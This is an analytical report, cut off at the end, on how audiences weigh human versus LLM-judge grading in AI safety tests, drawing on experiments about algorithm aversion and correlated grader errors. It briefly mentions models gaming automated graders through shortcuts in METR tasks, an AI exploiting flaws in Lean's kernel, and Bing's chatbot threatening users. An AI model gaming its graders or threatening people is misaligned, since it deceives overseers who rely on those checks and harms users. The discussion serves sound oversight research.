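|---|---|---|
| Market data, applied uniformly | $19.8 million | $11.2 million |
| Loan officers' judgment | $22.1 million | $19.9 million |

When the bank's method looked solid, auditors who received evidence from the AI system proposed corrections 43% smaller than auditors who received the same evidence from people. When the bank's method looked subjective, the source of the evidence made no significant difference. The auditors seem to have discounted the AI system's evidence only when the bank's method gave them a credible alternative.

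They did so although their firm had approved both sources. Both groups agreed strongly that the firm regarded their source as credible, with averages of 5.9 for the specialists and 5.6 for the AI system on a seven-point scale. Official endorsement of an automated grader may therefore not be enough to make professionals rely on it.

The researchers excluded 29 auditors who could not correctly recall who had supplied the evidence or how the bank had made its estimate. With these auditors included, the difference between the two rows of the table is not statistically significant. Excluding inattentive participants is common, but a finding that depends on it needs replication. In the published version, Commerford and colleagues report that auditors with AI evidence proposed smaller corrections, "particularly" when the company had used relatively objective inputs.

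In AI safety, the bank corresponds to a developer who says its model is safe, and the firm's evidence to a test result that suggests otherwise. A developer with a tidy, quantitative safety case might more easily persuade a regulator to discount a warning from an LLM judge than one from an expert. However, the experiment covers only bad news. If regulators also discount favourable automated grades, the same habit would make them more cautious.

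Ulla and Commerford later compared auditors' reliance on algorithms that learn from new data with their reliance on static ones, in a study described in *Study: Auditors trust adaptive AI more when uncertainty rises* (Gies College of Business, 2025). Experienced auditors relied more on the learning algorithm, especially when the estimate was very uncertain. The account mentions no comparison with a human adviser, so we can't tell from it whether auditors would have relied on a learning algorithm as much as on the specialists.

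### Experts, contractors, juries and algorithms

Safety tests use both virologists and crowd workers, and an audience may not give their judgments equal weight. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) showed 93 American Facebook users decisions to remove a post or leave it up. Each participant saw four decisions, one each attributed to a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts and a jury of users. The researchers chose contested posts involving incitement, hate speech or misinformation. They invented the decisions and their sources and assigned them at random, which participants learned only afterwards.

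Participants rated each process on five questions, which covered satisfaction with the decision, trust, fairness, whether Facebook should keep using the process, and whether it should have the authority to decide. On the combined scale, which spans 20 points, the expert panel scored 1.8 points above the algorithm and 1.7 above the jury, and both differences were significant. The contractor scored 0.8 points above the algorithm, a difference that could well be due to chance.

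The expert panel was the only human process that clearly beat the algorithm. With 93 participants, the study could have missed a moderate advantage for contractors, but nothing in it suggests that having just any human decide is enough. When participants compared the four processes directly, 46% chose the contractor as the least impartial and 51% chose the algorithm as the most impartial. Yet 34% called the algorithm the least trustworthy, almost as many as chose the contractor (35%). Of the participants, 42% wrote in some form that several moderators are more trustworthy or impartial than one. A safety report that mentions three human graders per answer may therefore gain more credibility from the number of graders than from their being human.

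Pan and colleagues had expected independence from Facebook to matter a great deal. A quarter of participants worried that contractors would carry out Facebook's agenda, and 16% worried that Facebook could program its biases into the algorithm. But of the 25 people who considered the expert panel the most impartial, only two gave its independence as a reason, while six mentioned training and knowledge. These numbers are very small, and people don't always know why they trust someone, but the answers give some reason to doubt that lay readers value an evaluator's independence as much as specialists in AI governance do.

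Participants' agreement with the decision mattered far more than who had made it. Agreement could move the legitimacy score by about 7.4 points, four times the gap between experts and algorithms. A reader already convinced that AI is dangerous will probably accept a finding of danger from almost any grader. Moderation decisions depend partly on values, and the researchers chose divisive posts, so prior opinions may matter less when the question is whether a model gave correct instructions for growing a pathogen, though they may matter just as much when it is whether the model's risk is acceptable.

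### Evidence that people prefer the machine

Bambauer and Risch argue in *Worse Than Human?* that legal scholars have exaggerated the public's dislike of algorithms. They collected 3,971 usable responses from Americans, each about one of four hypothetical decisions: a coffee shop's gift card, a traffic fine, a bank loan, or a place in a clinical trial. The survey randomly assigned each respondent a human or an algorithm as the decision-maker. It then described the error rate, speed, cost and access to private information of both, and let respondents keep the one they were assigned or switch to the other.

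When the error rates were unknown and everything else was equal, 65% of respondents chose the human over the algorithm. The share was 60% when both had low error rates and 64% when both had high ones. Respondents clearly preferred people at first, but many switched to the algorithm when it was faster or offered better terms, such as a fine of $200 instead of $300. Relative cost and benefit affected choices more than relative accuracy did. Respondents also tended to stay with whichever decision-maker the software first assigned them.

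The respondents who switched to the algorithm benefited from doing so, but someone who reads a safety report gains little from cheap grading, since the savings go to the developer. Bambauer and Risch's findings therefore help explain why developers are comfortable with automated graders, but give less reason to expect the public to be. For readers who don't share in the savings, the 65% who preferred a human when all else was equal are probably the better guide.

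Some groups do regard algorithms as fairer even without such benefits. *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2022) reviews several examples. Marcinkowski and colleagues found that students considered university admissions by algorithm fairer and less biased than admissions by a committee. In an experiment by Miller and Keiser, Black participants preferred red-light cameras to a police officer after seeing a picture suggesting that the local police had too few Black officers. These participants had reason to distrust the local police. People who distrust an AI company might likewise prefer an automated score to the opinion of its staff, provided they believed that the company had not tampered with the software.

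The most technical audience in this literature also views machine assessments favourably. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, in which papers received both AI and human reviews. Authors, reviewers and senior committee members returned 5,834 survey responses, 2,009 about AI reviews and 3,825 about human reviews. They rated the AI reviews higher on six of nine criteria. Reviewers thought that the AI raised points a person would have struggled to catch, but also missed points a person would probably have caught.

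These ratings do not isolate the effect of the label, because the AI and human reviewers wrote different texts, and the AI reviews may have been better on those six criteria. People also chose whether to respond, and those with strong views may have been more likely to do so. But respondents knew which reviews came from AI and still gave them higher marks. Most reviewers nevertheless reported that the AI reviews had not changed their evaluation of the paper. They may have found nothing in the reviews to disagree with, or they may have admired them without giving them much weight.

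### Which tasks favour the machine

Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, estimate the average effect behind these conflicting findings. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) analysed 440 effects from 76,142 participants over two decades of consumer research. On average, people were slightly averse to AI (d = −0.21). This means that a randomly chosen person who dealt with a human would respond more favourably than a randomly chosen person who dealt with AI about 56% of the time. The effect varied widely between domains and with the name given to the technology. Zehnle and colleagues also think that resistance to AI is changing rapidly and is often an artifact of how researchers study it.

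Qin, Lu and colleagues' meta-analysis, *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (2025), covers 163 studies and 93 kinds of decision. They propose that people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than humans at the task and don't think the task requires attention to a person's individual circumstances. The paper's supplement repeats the analysis in several ways, three of which are shown in the table. Positive figures mean that people preferred AI.

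| Type of task | Tasks divided at the median | Without eight outliers | Without lower-quality studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI seen as capable, task impersonal | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| AI seen as capable, task personal | −0.36 | −0.43 | −0.39 |
| AI seen as less capable, task personal | −0.40 | −0.36 | −0.44 |
| AI seen as less capable, task impersonal | −0.70 | −0.47 | −0.67 |

MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* reports that people prefer AI for predicting a product's sales or estimating the period of a painting. They resist it for diagnosing skin cancer, where AI does at least as well as doctors, because they want someone to consider their own case. Running an experiment with human participants is less personal, but people resist AI there because they doubt its ability.

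Grading a safety test is an impersonal task, since no one's individual circumstances are at issue. If the framework is right, the audience's reaction depends on whether it thinks the machine grades better than people, and the difference between the two impersonal rows of the table is large. Labeling a grader as an LLM could raise trust in it among engineers who have seen it outperform non-experts, and lower trust in the same grader among officials who associate language models with invented facts. MIT Sloan makes a similar point about hiring, where a recruiter may see CV screening as routine work that AI does better, while applicants consider it personal.

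In the supplement, the average was slightly against AI (−0.20) even for impersonal tasks that coders had rated as highly analytical. Developers therefore cannot count on persuading readers by describing grading as a technical exercise.

Studies disagree about how high stakes affect people's views of human and algorithmic decisions. Bambauer and Risch found that the preference for humans rose slightly with the importance of the decision. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach report that Araujo and colleagues found the opposite, with people considering algorithms fairer when the consequences were severe. How easily a task can be quantified may be a better guide. Nagtegaal found that public employees considered human decisions fairer for complex tasks that are hard to quantify, and algorithmic decisions fairer for simpler ones. If AI evaluations follow this pattern, audiences would accept software that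 marks multiple-choice answers more readily than software that decides whether a model has been manipulative.

The framework does not support precise forecasts. Coders, not participants, rated how capable AI seemed at each task. Results also vary widely within each type of task. Even for impersonal tasks at which AI seems capable, the researchers' 80% prediction interval for a new study runs from −0.26 to 0.66, so a new study could plausibly find aversion. The most recent articles in the meta-analysis date from 2022. Language models have since become far more capable, and many more people have used one, so some tasks may now belong in a different row of the table.

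### Adding a person to an automated process

Developers usually combine the two kinds of grading. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach tested how such combinations affect perceived fairness. Their 1,598 American participants read about decisions on where to send police patrols, whom to admit to a school, and where to settle refugees. Each participant encountered one of four procedures:

- An official analyses every case and decides.
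- An algorithm assesses every case, and an official also analyses every case before deciding.
- An algorithm assesses every case, and an official decides, but analyses only some of the cases.
- An algorithm decides, and no one can override it.

Participants judged the procedure without knowing how any case turned out. They considered the algorithm combined with a full human analysis the fairest. They rated the official alone and the algorithm with an occasional human analysis equally fair, and full automation the least fair.

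Participants therefore saw a process with a little human involvement as being as fair as one that relied on human judgment throughout. This finding may not apply when a developer has experts grade 50 answers and an LLM judge grade the rest. The official in the experiment had discretion in every case, while an expert who checks a sample may be able to correct only those answers, or may only report an error rate. Participants also had no way of knowing whether such checks catch many mistakes, which is a separate question from whether they seem fair.

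Hermstrüwer and Langenbach found that participants' estimates of the procedures' accuracy partly explained the differences in their fairness ratings. Researchers who asked only about fairness would mistake some of these beliefs about accuracy for a preference about procedure.

A mixed human-AI label does not always improve on a purely human one. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) examined how information about a source affects people's judgments of fallacious arguments. Participants rated their trust in a commenter labelled human, AI, "Human+AI" or "AI+Human", or given no label.

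| Label | Average trust | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.69 | 3.52 to 3.86 |
| Human+AI | 3.39 | 3.21 to 3.56 |
| AI+Human | 3.06 | 2.88 to 3.23 |
| AI | 2.93 | 2.76 to 3.10 |
| No label | 2.83 | 2.65 to 3.01 |

Here the combination did worse than the human alone, whereas in the experiment on government decisions the best combination did better. The reason may be that the label "Human+AI" does not specify who did what, so readers may assume the human did less. In the government study, the officials did a full analysis of their own in addition to the algorithm's, so the algorithm could only add to their work. The description "AI-assisted expert review" could be just as vague, and a report that uses it might benefit from a sentence on what the experts did.

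The commenters without a label did no better than those labelled as AI. Anthropic did not name the grader of the refusal test in its card for Fable 5.1. If this result carries over, readers will trust the grading less than they would if it were labelled as human. They may assume that a machine did it, or they may distrust anyone who doesn't tell them who did.

A human label also has to be believable. In *Same Feedback, Different Source* (2026), learners received feedback on computing tasks that was labeled as coming from either AI or a human teaching assistant. Of the 50 people in the teaching-assistant group, 23 did not believe the label, while participants readily believed the AI labels. The researchers suspect that these online participants knew a lot about AI, and that earlier questions about AI may have made them suspicious. Readers of a system card have at least as much reason for suspicion,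 since they know that the company could have used its own model. A statement that "experts reviewed the results" may do little to convince them unless the report gives the experts' number and qualifications or an outsider confirms it.

Developers can also make automated verdicts more acceptable without adding a person. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, asked 4,250 people, representative of the German population in age, gender and education, about decisions on refugees, daycare places and university admission. An official or an automated system made each decision and gave one of five levels of explanation. From least to most detailed, these were no reason, an empty reference to "applicable regulations", a statement of the general rule, and two kinds of individual explanation, one naming the facts that led to the outcome and the other describing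 what would have had to be different for another outcome.

Henning and Langenbach's participants considered automated decisions less fair than human ones when neither came with good reasons. Individual reasons made both seem fairer, but helped the automated decisions more, so the gap narrowed and in some cases nearly closed. An LLM judge can easily supply a reason for every grade. In *Aligning Human and LLM Judgments* (2024), people who worked with LLM judges trusted them equally whether the judge scored single answers or compared pairs, but said the quality of the explanations affected their trust. However, a fluent explanation can accompany a wrong grade. Henning and Langenbach measured whether reasons make a decision seem fair, and a bad reason might do that too.

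### From online panels to regulators

Crowd workers and online panels are a reasonable stand-in for members of the public who read about a safety test in the news. Both groups have little time, little expertise and only a short description of who did the grading. The best guess is that the machine label puts a verdict at a small disadvantage with such readers, perhaps between 0.2 and 0.5 standard deviations. The tasks in these experiments are a poorer match. Loans, school places and refugee cases concern individuals who want someone to consider their situation, which is one of the two conditions under which people resist AI. A test of whether a model helps with weapons has no applicant, which is a reason to expect less aversion than in these experiments, at least among readers who think software can do the job.

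Regulators differ more from the participants. They read long reports instead of one-line descriptions, can ask the developer for transcripts, and may have to defend their conclusions in court. These conditions should make them rely less on whether a verdict is labeled as human or machine. *Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists* (Commerford and Holman, 2022) suggests that auditors use the source as a mental shortcut mainly when they aren't thinking hard about the evidence. But a regulator with several 200-page system cards to read will not think hard about every table. The auditors in the experiment on the fictional bank were trained professionals who presumably also knew how to weigh evidence, and their proposed corrections still differed by more than $8 million. That experiment is the best available guide to how regulators would respond,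 but it is a single study with a fragile interaction.

AI safety testing has two features that could make the aversion stronger, and none of the experiments described here reproduces either. An LLM judge may be related to the model it grades, whereas the statistical model in the loan experiment had nothing in common with the applicants. Human review in safety testing also often adds independence, but the loan analyst worked for the same bank that used the model.

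Researchers could test this directly without much difficulty. They could give officials, engineers and ordinary readers the same one-page finding, and vary whether the answers were graded by crowd workers, experts, an LLM judge, or an LLM judge with an expert-checked sample. They would also have to vary whether the developer or an outside institute ran the test. Each reader would rate how likely the finding is to be true, say separately whether the right people reached it properly, and then recommend whether to release the model. The recommendation is needed because the auditors acted less on the AI system's evidence even though they acknowledged that their firm found the system credible.

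## Reasons to give a human verdict more weight, and how good they are

Readers who trust a human verdict more than an automated one may be right to do so, even if they can't explain why. The human verdict could be more accurate, because an LLM judge may share the tested model's blind spots and a person may not. Two other reasons mainly concern legitimacy. A named person can answer for a verdict, and some people think only humans should decide what counts as harm. People also overestimate how well they understand human judgment, and professionals can gain from overruling a machine, but these last two reasons explain the preference without justifying it.

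### Shared error

A model sometimes gives a harmful answer because it fails to recognise the harm. An automated judge with similar training may miss it too and mark the answer safe.

Suppose two graders each miss 10% of unsafe answers. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of them. If their errors are correlated, the share that both miss is

p² + φp(1 − p)

where p is each grader's miss rate and φ (phi) is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. With φ = 0.8, both miss 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.09 = 8.2%. The second grader then catches only 18% of what the first one missed, compared with 90% if the errors were independent.

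A judge's errors can correlate with those of the tested model, just as they can with another grader's. If the model gives unsafe answers only when it fails to detect the danger, a judge that misses just 10% of unsafe answers in general would pass 82% of that model's unsafe answers when their errors correlate at 0.8. But a model can also detect a danger and help anyway, for instance after a user has drawn it into a role play. The judge may catch such answers easily, because the user has not drawn it into the role play.

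By the same arithmetic, a second grader can be useful without being very accurate. If a judge misses 10% of unsafe answers and a person independently misses 30%, then only 3% get past both. If the second grader is instead a related judge that also misses 10%, but its misses have a 0.8 correlation with the first judge's, the share that gets past both is 8.2%. This supports adding human review to automated grading, but not replacing the judge with this person, who would miss 30% working alone.

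Measured correlations are below 0.8 but far from zero. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had language models choose the better of two answers and compared their choices with trusted labels. They tested leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and smaller models whose weights anyone can download. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models decide whether one sentence follows from another or which of two explanations is more plausible, on items that 100 people had also labelled.

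Kohli expresses the result as a number of effective votes, k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of judges and φ is their average correlation. The nine models were equivalent to between 2.2 and 2.5 independent judges, and ten human labels to between 4.0 and 5.8, which corresponds to a correlation between 0.08 and 0.16 for the human labels. Human errors are therefore correlated too, although they seem to overlap less than the models' errors. The last column of the table applies the formula for joint misses to each correlation.

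| Graders | Error correlation | Both miss, if each misses 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Three leading models, safety data (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.60 | 6.4% |
| Three leading models, general data (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 6.0% |
| Nine models (Kohli) | 0.33 to 0.39 | 4.0% to 4.5% |
| Human annotators (Kohli) | 0.08 to 0.16 | 1.7% to 2.5% |
| A leading model and a smaller one, general data (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.07 | 1.6% |

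The comparison probably makes people look better than they are. Kohli counts the majority view of the 100 annotators as the truth, so a mistake that most of them make doesn't count as a mistake. If the models are all right where the majority is wrong, that counts as a shared error by the models. This difficulty also arises in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), where two different kinds of automated grader agreed with each other more than with the human labels. The researchers could not tell whether the cause was shared training, overly literal reading or disagreement among the human raters.

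Expert graders' judgments in a safety test may also overlap more than those of Kohli's annotators did. Kohli's estimate treats annotators as interchangeable, so it leaves out the overlap between particular people with the same training. Graders who work from the same rubric will share its gaps, and experts who discuss an answer before settling on a grade no longer judge it independently.

The most useful figure would be the correlation between the errors of human graders and those of an LLM judge on the same safety test. Kohli's data provide only weak, indirect evidence of this, because they show that the models tended to disagree with one another on the items that also divided people (rank correlation 0.30). People and models therefore seem to find some of the same items difficult.

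Anthropic's advice to choose a judge unrelated to the tested model may help less than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' errors overlap more when the models come from the same developer, but also when they are individually accurate. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, the error correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Hossain and colleagues found hardly any difference among leading models, with correlations of 0.40 within one company's range and 0.42 across companies. In their data, a leading model and a much weaker one had the most independent errors, so a different perspective can come from another model as well as from a person.

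Overlap of this kind affects scores. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine models judged free-text answers without seeing the correct solutions. One judge, the largest of three Qwen models, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, which had an answer key, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. All nine judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A good answer key would presumably reduce the problem, because the judge would depend less on its own knowledge. Safety tests for manipulative answers have no such key, so the case for a human grader is stronger there.

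### Accountability

A named expert can explain a grade, and can lose a job or a licence, or in some circumstances be sued, over a careless one. An LLM judge faces none of these penalties. If the threat of them makes the expert more careful, accountability also improves accuracy. This only works if someone can find out that a grade was wrong and the person who gave it faces the consequences.

Safety reports seldom meet these conditions. Under the STREAM standard, a report should state the number of graders and their qualifications, but it need not name them. Nobody can show that a grader was careless when the true answer is unknown. Sanctions can also distort judgment, because a grader who expects blame for missing a danger but not for raising a false alarm has good reason to mark every doubtful answer unsafe.

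An organisation can answer for an automated score just as it answers for its employees' work. A regulator can fine a developer for a misleading safety claim whether a microbiologist or a language model did the grading, and the developer can pay far more than the microbiologist could. A named individual can also take responsibility for work that software did. AI models produced the mathematics and the first draft of Turturean (2026), *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*, which settles a long-open question about quantum computers. David Turturean, who set up and ran the system, reviewed and edited the draft and, according to the paper, "is responsible for its correctness".

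A developer could also have a named officer sign for its automated grades. The officer could defend the choice of judge, the rubric and the checks, but probably not each of 10,000 grades, whereas an expert who graded 50 answers could discuss every one. The expert is more useful to a reader who wants to contest a particular grade, but the developer is enough for one who wants someone held responsible for a false claim.

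### The illusion of understanding

People may trust human graders because they believe they can follow a person's reasoning. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues tested this belief in experiments that Young (2022) describes in *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable as those made by algorithms*. Online participants read about a human expert or an algorithm judging a defendant's risk of reoffending, looking for disease in an MRI scan, or choosing a job candidate from a video interview. In all three cases, participants thought they understood the human's process better.

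Other participants first had to explain how the person or the algorithm would reach the decision. They then rated their understanding of both lower, but the drop was larger for the person, and in some cases the gap between the two disappeared. Much of the understanding that participants thought they had of human experts was therefore an illusion.

Bonezzi and colleagues think people project their own way of deciding onto other people more than onto algorithms. Telling participants that even non-experts could easily judge the risk of reoffending made them feel they understood the human expert better, but not the algorithm. Thinking about how they differed from a radiologist made participants feel they understood the radiologist less, while thinking about how they differed from an algorithm had no such effect.

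If readers of safety reports do the same, the illusion should be strongest for judgments that anyone could imagine making, such as whether an answer is insulting. It should be weaker for a virologist's verdict on a laboratory protocol, because most readers know they could not judge the protocol themselves.

Understanding would be a good reason for trust if readers could use it to detect mistakes. A report lets them do this if it prints an expert's reasons for a few difficult grades, but not if it only mentions experts. Young offers a better defence of trust in experts. Becoming a judge, for example, takes years of competition, so holding the position is evidence of competence. A solid record of good decisions could likewise be evidence of an algorithm's competence. This defence relies on a track record, so it would work even if nobody could follow the expert's reasoning.

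### Authority over values

Some grading questions are factual, such as whether an answer contains a working recipe for a toxin, but others are partly moral, such as whether it is harmful to tell a drug user how to inject more safely. Someone might accept that an LLM judge applies a definition of harm perfectly and still object that a machine should not decide moral questions.

Two laboratory experiments in early 2020 examined what people want from a human decision-maker in a moral matter. Students worked in pairs on a tedious computer task and earned a joint budget. The computer doubled one partner's earnings at random, which made the fair split debatable. Other participants, the deciders, had each chosen one of six rules for dividing the money, and a lottery had selected one of their choices. The workers did not know which rule had been selected, but they could pay a small fee to choose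 who would apply it to them.

In the first experiment, workers could choose between a human decider, who could freely switch to another rule after seeing each partner's work, and a computer, which could not. Of 60 workers, 55% paid for the human, 18% paid for the computer and the rest had no preference. In the second experiment, the human decider would lose all payment if they switched. Only 14% of 58 workers chose the human, 19% chose the computer and 67% had no preference.

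The workers seem to have valued discretion and cared little whether a human applied a fixed rule. This also counts against accountability as the source of the preference, because the workers could still have blamed a person who was bound by the rule, yet hardly anyone paid to have one. But the samples were small, and students at a technical university may be unusually comfortable with computers.

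Most human graders in safety tests resemble the decider in the second experiment. Evaluators want them to follow a rubric so that different graders reach the same result. A human grader who keeps strictly to the rubric has no more authority over values than an LLM judge that does the same. If human authority matters, it matters most for the people who write the rubric, rule on cases it doesn't cover, and decide how much harm is acceptable.

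The deciders' behaviour also shows a risk of discretion. The workers may have hoped for someone who would consider their particular case, but only five of the 35 deciders switched rules, and all five went back to the rule they had wanted before the lottery picked another. An expert with discretion over what counts as harm could likewise substitute their own preference for a rubric that other people had agreed on.

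### The professional's incentive to disagree

Experts who review automated grades have to show that their work is worth paying for. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) uses a mathematical model to show how this pressure can lead them to overrule an algorithm that is better than they are.

In the model, a worker predicts which of two equally likely outcomes will occur. The worker has private information and also sees an algorithm's prediction. Half the workers are skilled and more accurate than the algorithm, and the other half are less accurate. The workers know which group they're in, but the manager doesn't. The manager sees both predictions and then the outcome, and forms an opinion of the worker's skill. The worker cares only about that opinion.

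The firm would do best if skilled workers used their own information and weaker workers followed the algorithm, but this arrangement would not last. Suppose that there are equally many skilled and weaker workers, and that skilled workers are right 90% of the time, weaker ones 60% and the algorithm 80%. If only skilled workers contradicted the algorithm, contradicting it would prove that a worker was skilled. Skilled workers would agree with the algorithm 74% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) and weaker ones always would, so a worker who agreed with it would have about a 43% chance of being skilled (0.74 / 1.74). Every weaker worker would therefore be better off contradicting the algorithm.

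Weitzner shows that an equilibrium exists in which weaker workers sometimes contradict the algorithm when their own information differs. Predictions are then less accurate than they could be, and in some cases less accurate than the algorithm's own. The problem gets worse as the algorithm becomes less reliable, partly because skilled workers then disagree with it more often, which makes disagreement look more impressive.

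Some evidence fits the model. Weitzner cites a study of bail decisions in which 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it, although the judges may simply have been mistaken. In another study he cites, patients gave lower ratings to doctors who used computerised recommendations. Audiences can create the incentive themselves by thinking less of professionals who rely on a machine.

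The incentive could be stronger in safety testing. In Weitzner's model the manager eventually learns who was right, but if nobody ever learns whether an answer was dangerous, an expert risks little by overruling the automated judge. Weitzner also finds that honest reporting is always an equilibrium without an algorithm, since workers then have nothing to contradict. An evaluator could get close to this by having experts grade answers before they see the automated grades. If experts have seen the grades and changed many of them, the number of changes alone is poor evidence that the review improved anything.

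### Why suspicion can favour numbers

People have sometimes preferred numbers to expert judgment. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argues that institutions turn to numbers and mechanical rules when outsiders don't trust their experts. Nineteenth-century British actuaries had enough standing to tell a parliamentary committee that no formula could replace their judgment. The US Army Corps of Engineers had to defend its dams and waterways against railways, utilities and rival agencies, and developed increasingly strict rules for calculating costs and benefits. On this account, numbers are attractive because they appear to leave experts no room for favouritism.

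AI developers are under suspicion too. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points out that Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot had threatened users in 2023, and that most computer science faculty have at some point taken money from large technology companies or worked for them. The paper doesn't discuss Porter, but it describes the kind of distrust that he thinks drives institutions towards numbers.

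If Porter is right, a suspicious public should prefer a developer's automated score to the opinion of the developer's experts. A reader who distrusts Anthropic would believe the decline in Fable 5.1's refusal score and regard the milder verdict of the company's policy experts as an excuse. Participants in Mok and colleagues' loan experiment slightly preferred the human analyst, but they had no such reason to suspect the analyst.

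Porter's thesis and the experiments are therefore compatible. People may prefer a human to a machine when they know nothing against either, but prefer the machine when they think the human has something to gain. An independent expert avoids both objections by being human and having no stake in the verdict.

Grading by an LLM judge is not very mechanical, though, because the developer chooses the judge, writes the rubric and decides how strict to be, and could change any of these after seeing the first results. Casper and colleagues also warn that standardised measures are often poor proxies for real-world effects, citing a study which found that many tests of harmlessness mostly measured a model's general ability. Unless outsiders can inspect and repeat the grading, a score can therefore involve as much discretion as an expert's opinion while appearing to involve none.

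### Proofs that anyone can recheck

Mathematicians now readily accept some automated verdicts. Lean is a proof assistant, a program in which an author writes a proof so precisely that a computer can check every step. A small core component, the kernel, does the checking. Anyone who doubts the result can download the files and run the check again, without trusting the person or the AI that found the proof.

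The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a 2008 conjecture about polynomials, implies that on most random inputs a quantum computer cannot answer a yes-or-no question with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. In 2019 Scott Aaronson blogged about an attempted proof that turned out to be wrong. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) announced that the startup's research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, had found a proof on the third day of a run and that Lean had accepted it.

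Aaronson believed the new proof before he understood it. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), he says he did so because it had a Lean certificate and because human experts had already gone over it and understood it. The startup's announcement also reported Lean's acceptance and quoted four specialists who called the proof "a huge result". In the trade press, *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (Swayne, 2026) listed both the computer check and the researchers' review among its main points. Henry Yuen relied on less evidence when OpenAI's AI solved another problem, one he had worked on for years. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he presumes that the proof is correct and mentions a reported Lean version, though he had not yet had time to look at the write-up.

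The record so far justifies this trust. When Anthropic's models proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, the proof was 17.4 million lines of Lean. Aaronson (2026) observed in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that none of the AI results with Lean certificates had needed a retraction, while several without them had. But he noted that past errors in the kernel had allowed proofs that 0 = 1, and thought that a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit such flaws. Models can also exploit flaws in the automated graders of safety tests, as METR found when models took shortcuts in its tasks.

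Human reading still added a good deal to the Aaronson-Ambainis proof. Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026), in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, reorganised it into four main steps and connected each to earlier work, with some help from Anthropic's public models. They also describe a counterexample to a conjecture on which two other researchers had based an earlier plan for a proof. They accepted a weaker result for clarity. The original proof guarantees a variable whose influence is at least proportional to Var^(5/2)/d⁶, where Var measures how much the polynomial varies and d is its degree, while the simplified version guarantees only Var⁸/d¹². Their work made the theorem easier to understand and build on, but did not make it more certain, because the kernel had already checked the original proof.

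People also had to explain what the theorem means. After the announcement, a computer scientist told 137,000 followers on X that the dream of quantum supremacy was dead. Aaronson replied that the theorem rules out only one kind of quantum advantage, which he and most of his colleagues had never expected to exist, and does not affect the quantum method for factoring numbers. Lean could not have prevented this misunderstanding, because the proof was correct.

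An LLM judge offers much weaker assurance than Lean. Rerunning Lean's kernel confirms that each step of a proof follows from the last, while rerunning an LLM judge shows at most that it gives the same grade twice. Outsiders often cannot rerun the judge, because developers keep dangerous test questions secret. The closest equivalent to Lean in safety testing is a fixed rule, such as Anthropic's check on whether an attacking model has really encrypted a victim's files, and readers have little reason to want a person to repeat that check.

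Even with Lean, someone has to check that the formal statement means the same as the original conjecture, because the kernel will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Turturean thanks one colleague for auditing the proof and another for comments on the Lean version. Similarly, someone has to check that a safety test's rubric or rule captures the harm the test is supposed to measure, which rerunning the grader does not do.

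## How closely automated graders agree with people on safety

An LLM judge can give the same wrong grade twice, so researchers also compare its grades with people's. In some studies, LLM judges agree with people as closely as people agree with one another, while in others they rank answers roughly correctly but score them far too high.

### What a comparison with people can show

People who grade the same answers also disagree, so the standard for an automated grader is how often people agree with one another. Agreeing with an expert on 80% of answers is poor if two experts agree on 95%, but good if they agree on 75%.

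Scoring an automated judge by its agreement with human experts counts every disagreement as the judge's mistake, so it can favour the worse of two judges. Suppose experts correctly label 90% of answers as safe or unsafe. A judge that is always right will agree with them on 90% of the answers, while a judge that copies their labels, mistakes included, will agree on 100%. Researchers need a better reference, such as an answer key or later events, to show that a judge is more accurate than the experts.

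An automated judge can agree with individual people more closely than those people agree with one another. In a simple model, each person's score is the true severity of an answer plus a random error. If two people's scores correlate at R, a judge without errors would correlate with each of them at √R, which is higher. For R = 0.74, √R is 0.86. A judge that correlates with individuals at 0.80 would predict a large panel's average score better than a single person would. But the "true severity" in this model is only the panel's average opinion, so the judge gets no credit for noticing a danger that most people overlook.

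Knights, Conlan and colleagues (2026), at Westminster City Council in London, compared eight language models with a single analyst in *Generative Responsible AI Data Evaluation Schema (GRAIDES) for AI Assurance*. The analyst had checked 721 survey responses for 23 themes, a total of 16,583 yes-or-no decisions. The larger models found many themes that the analyst had not marked, and several models often made the same additions. With only one human reference, it is hard to tell whether the models marked themes too readily or the analyst missed some in such a long task. The models' agreement with one another doesn't show which explanation is right, because models share errors.

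### A panel of 112 people

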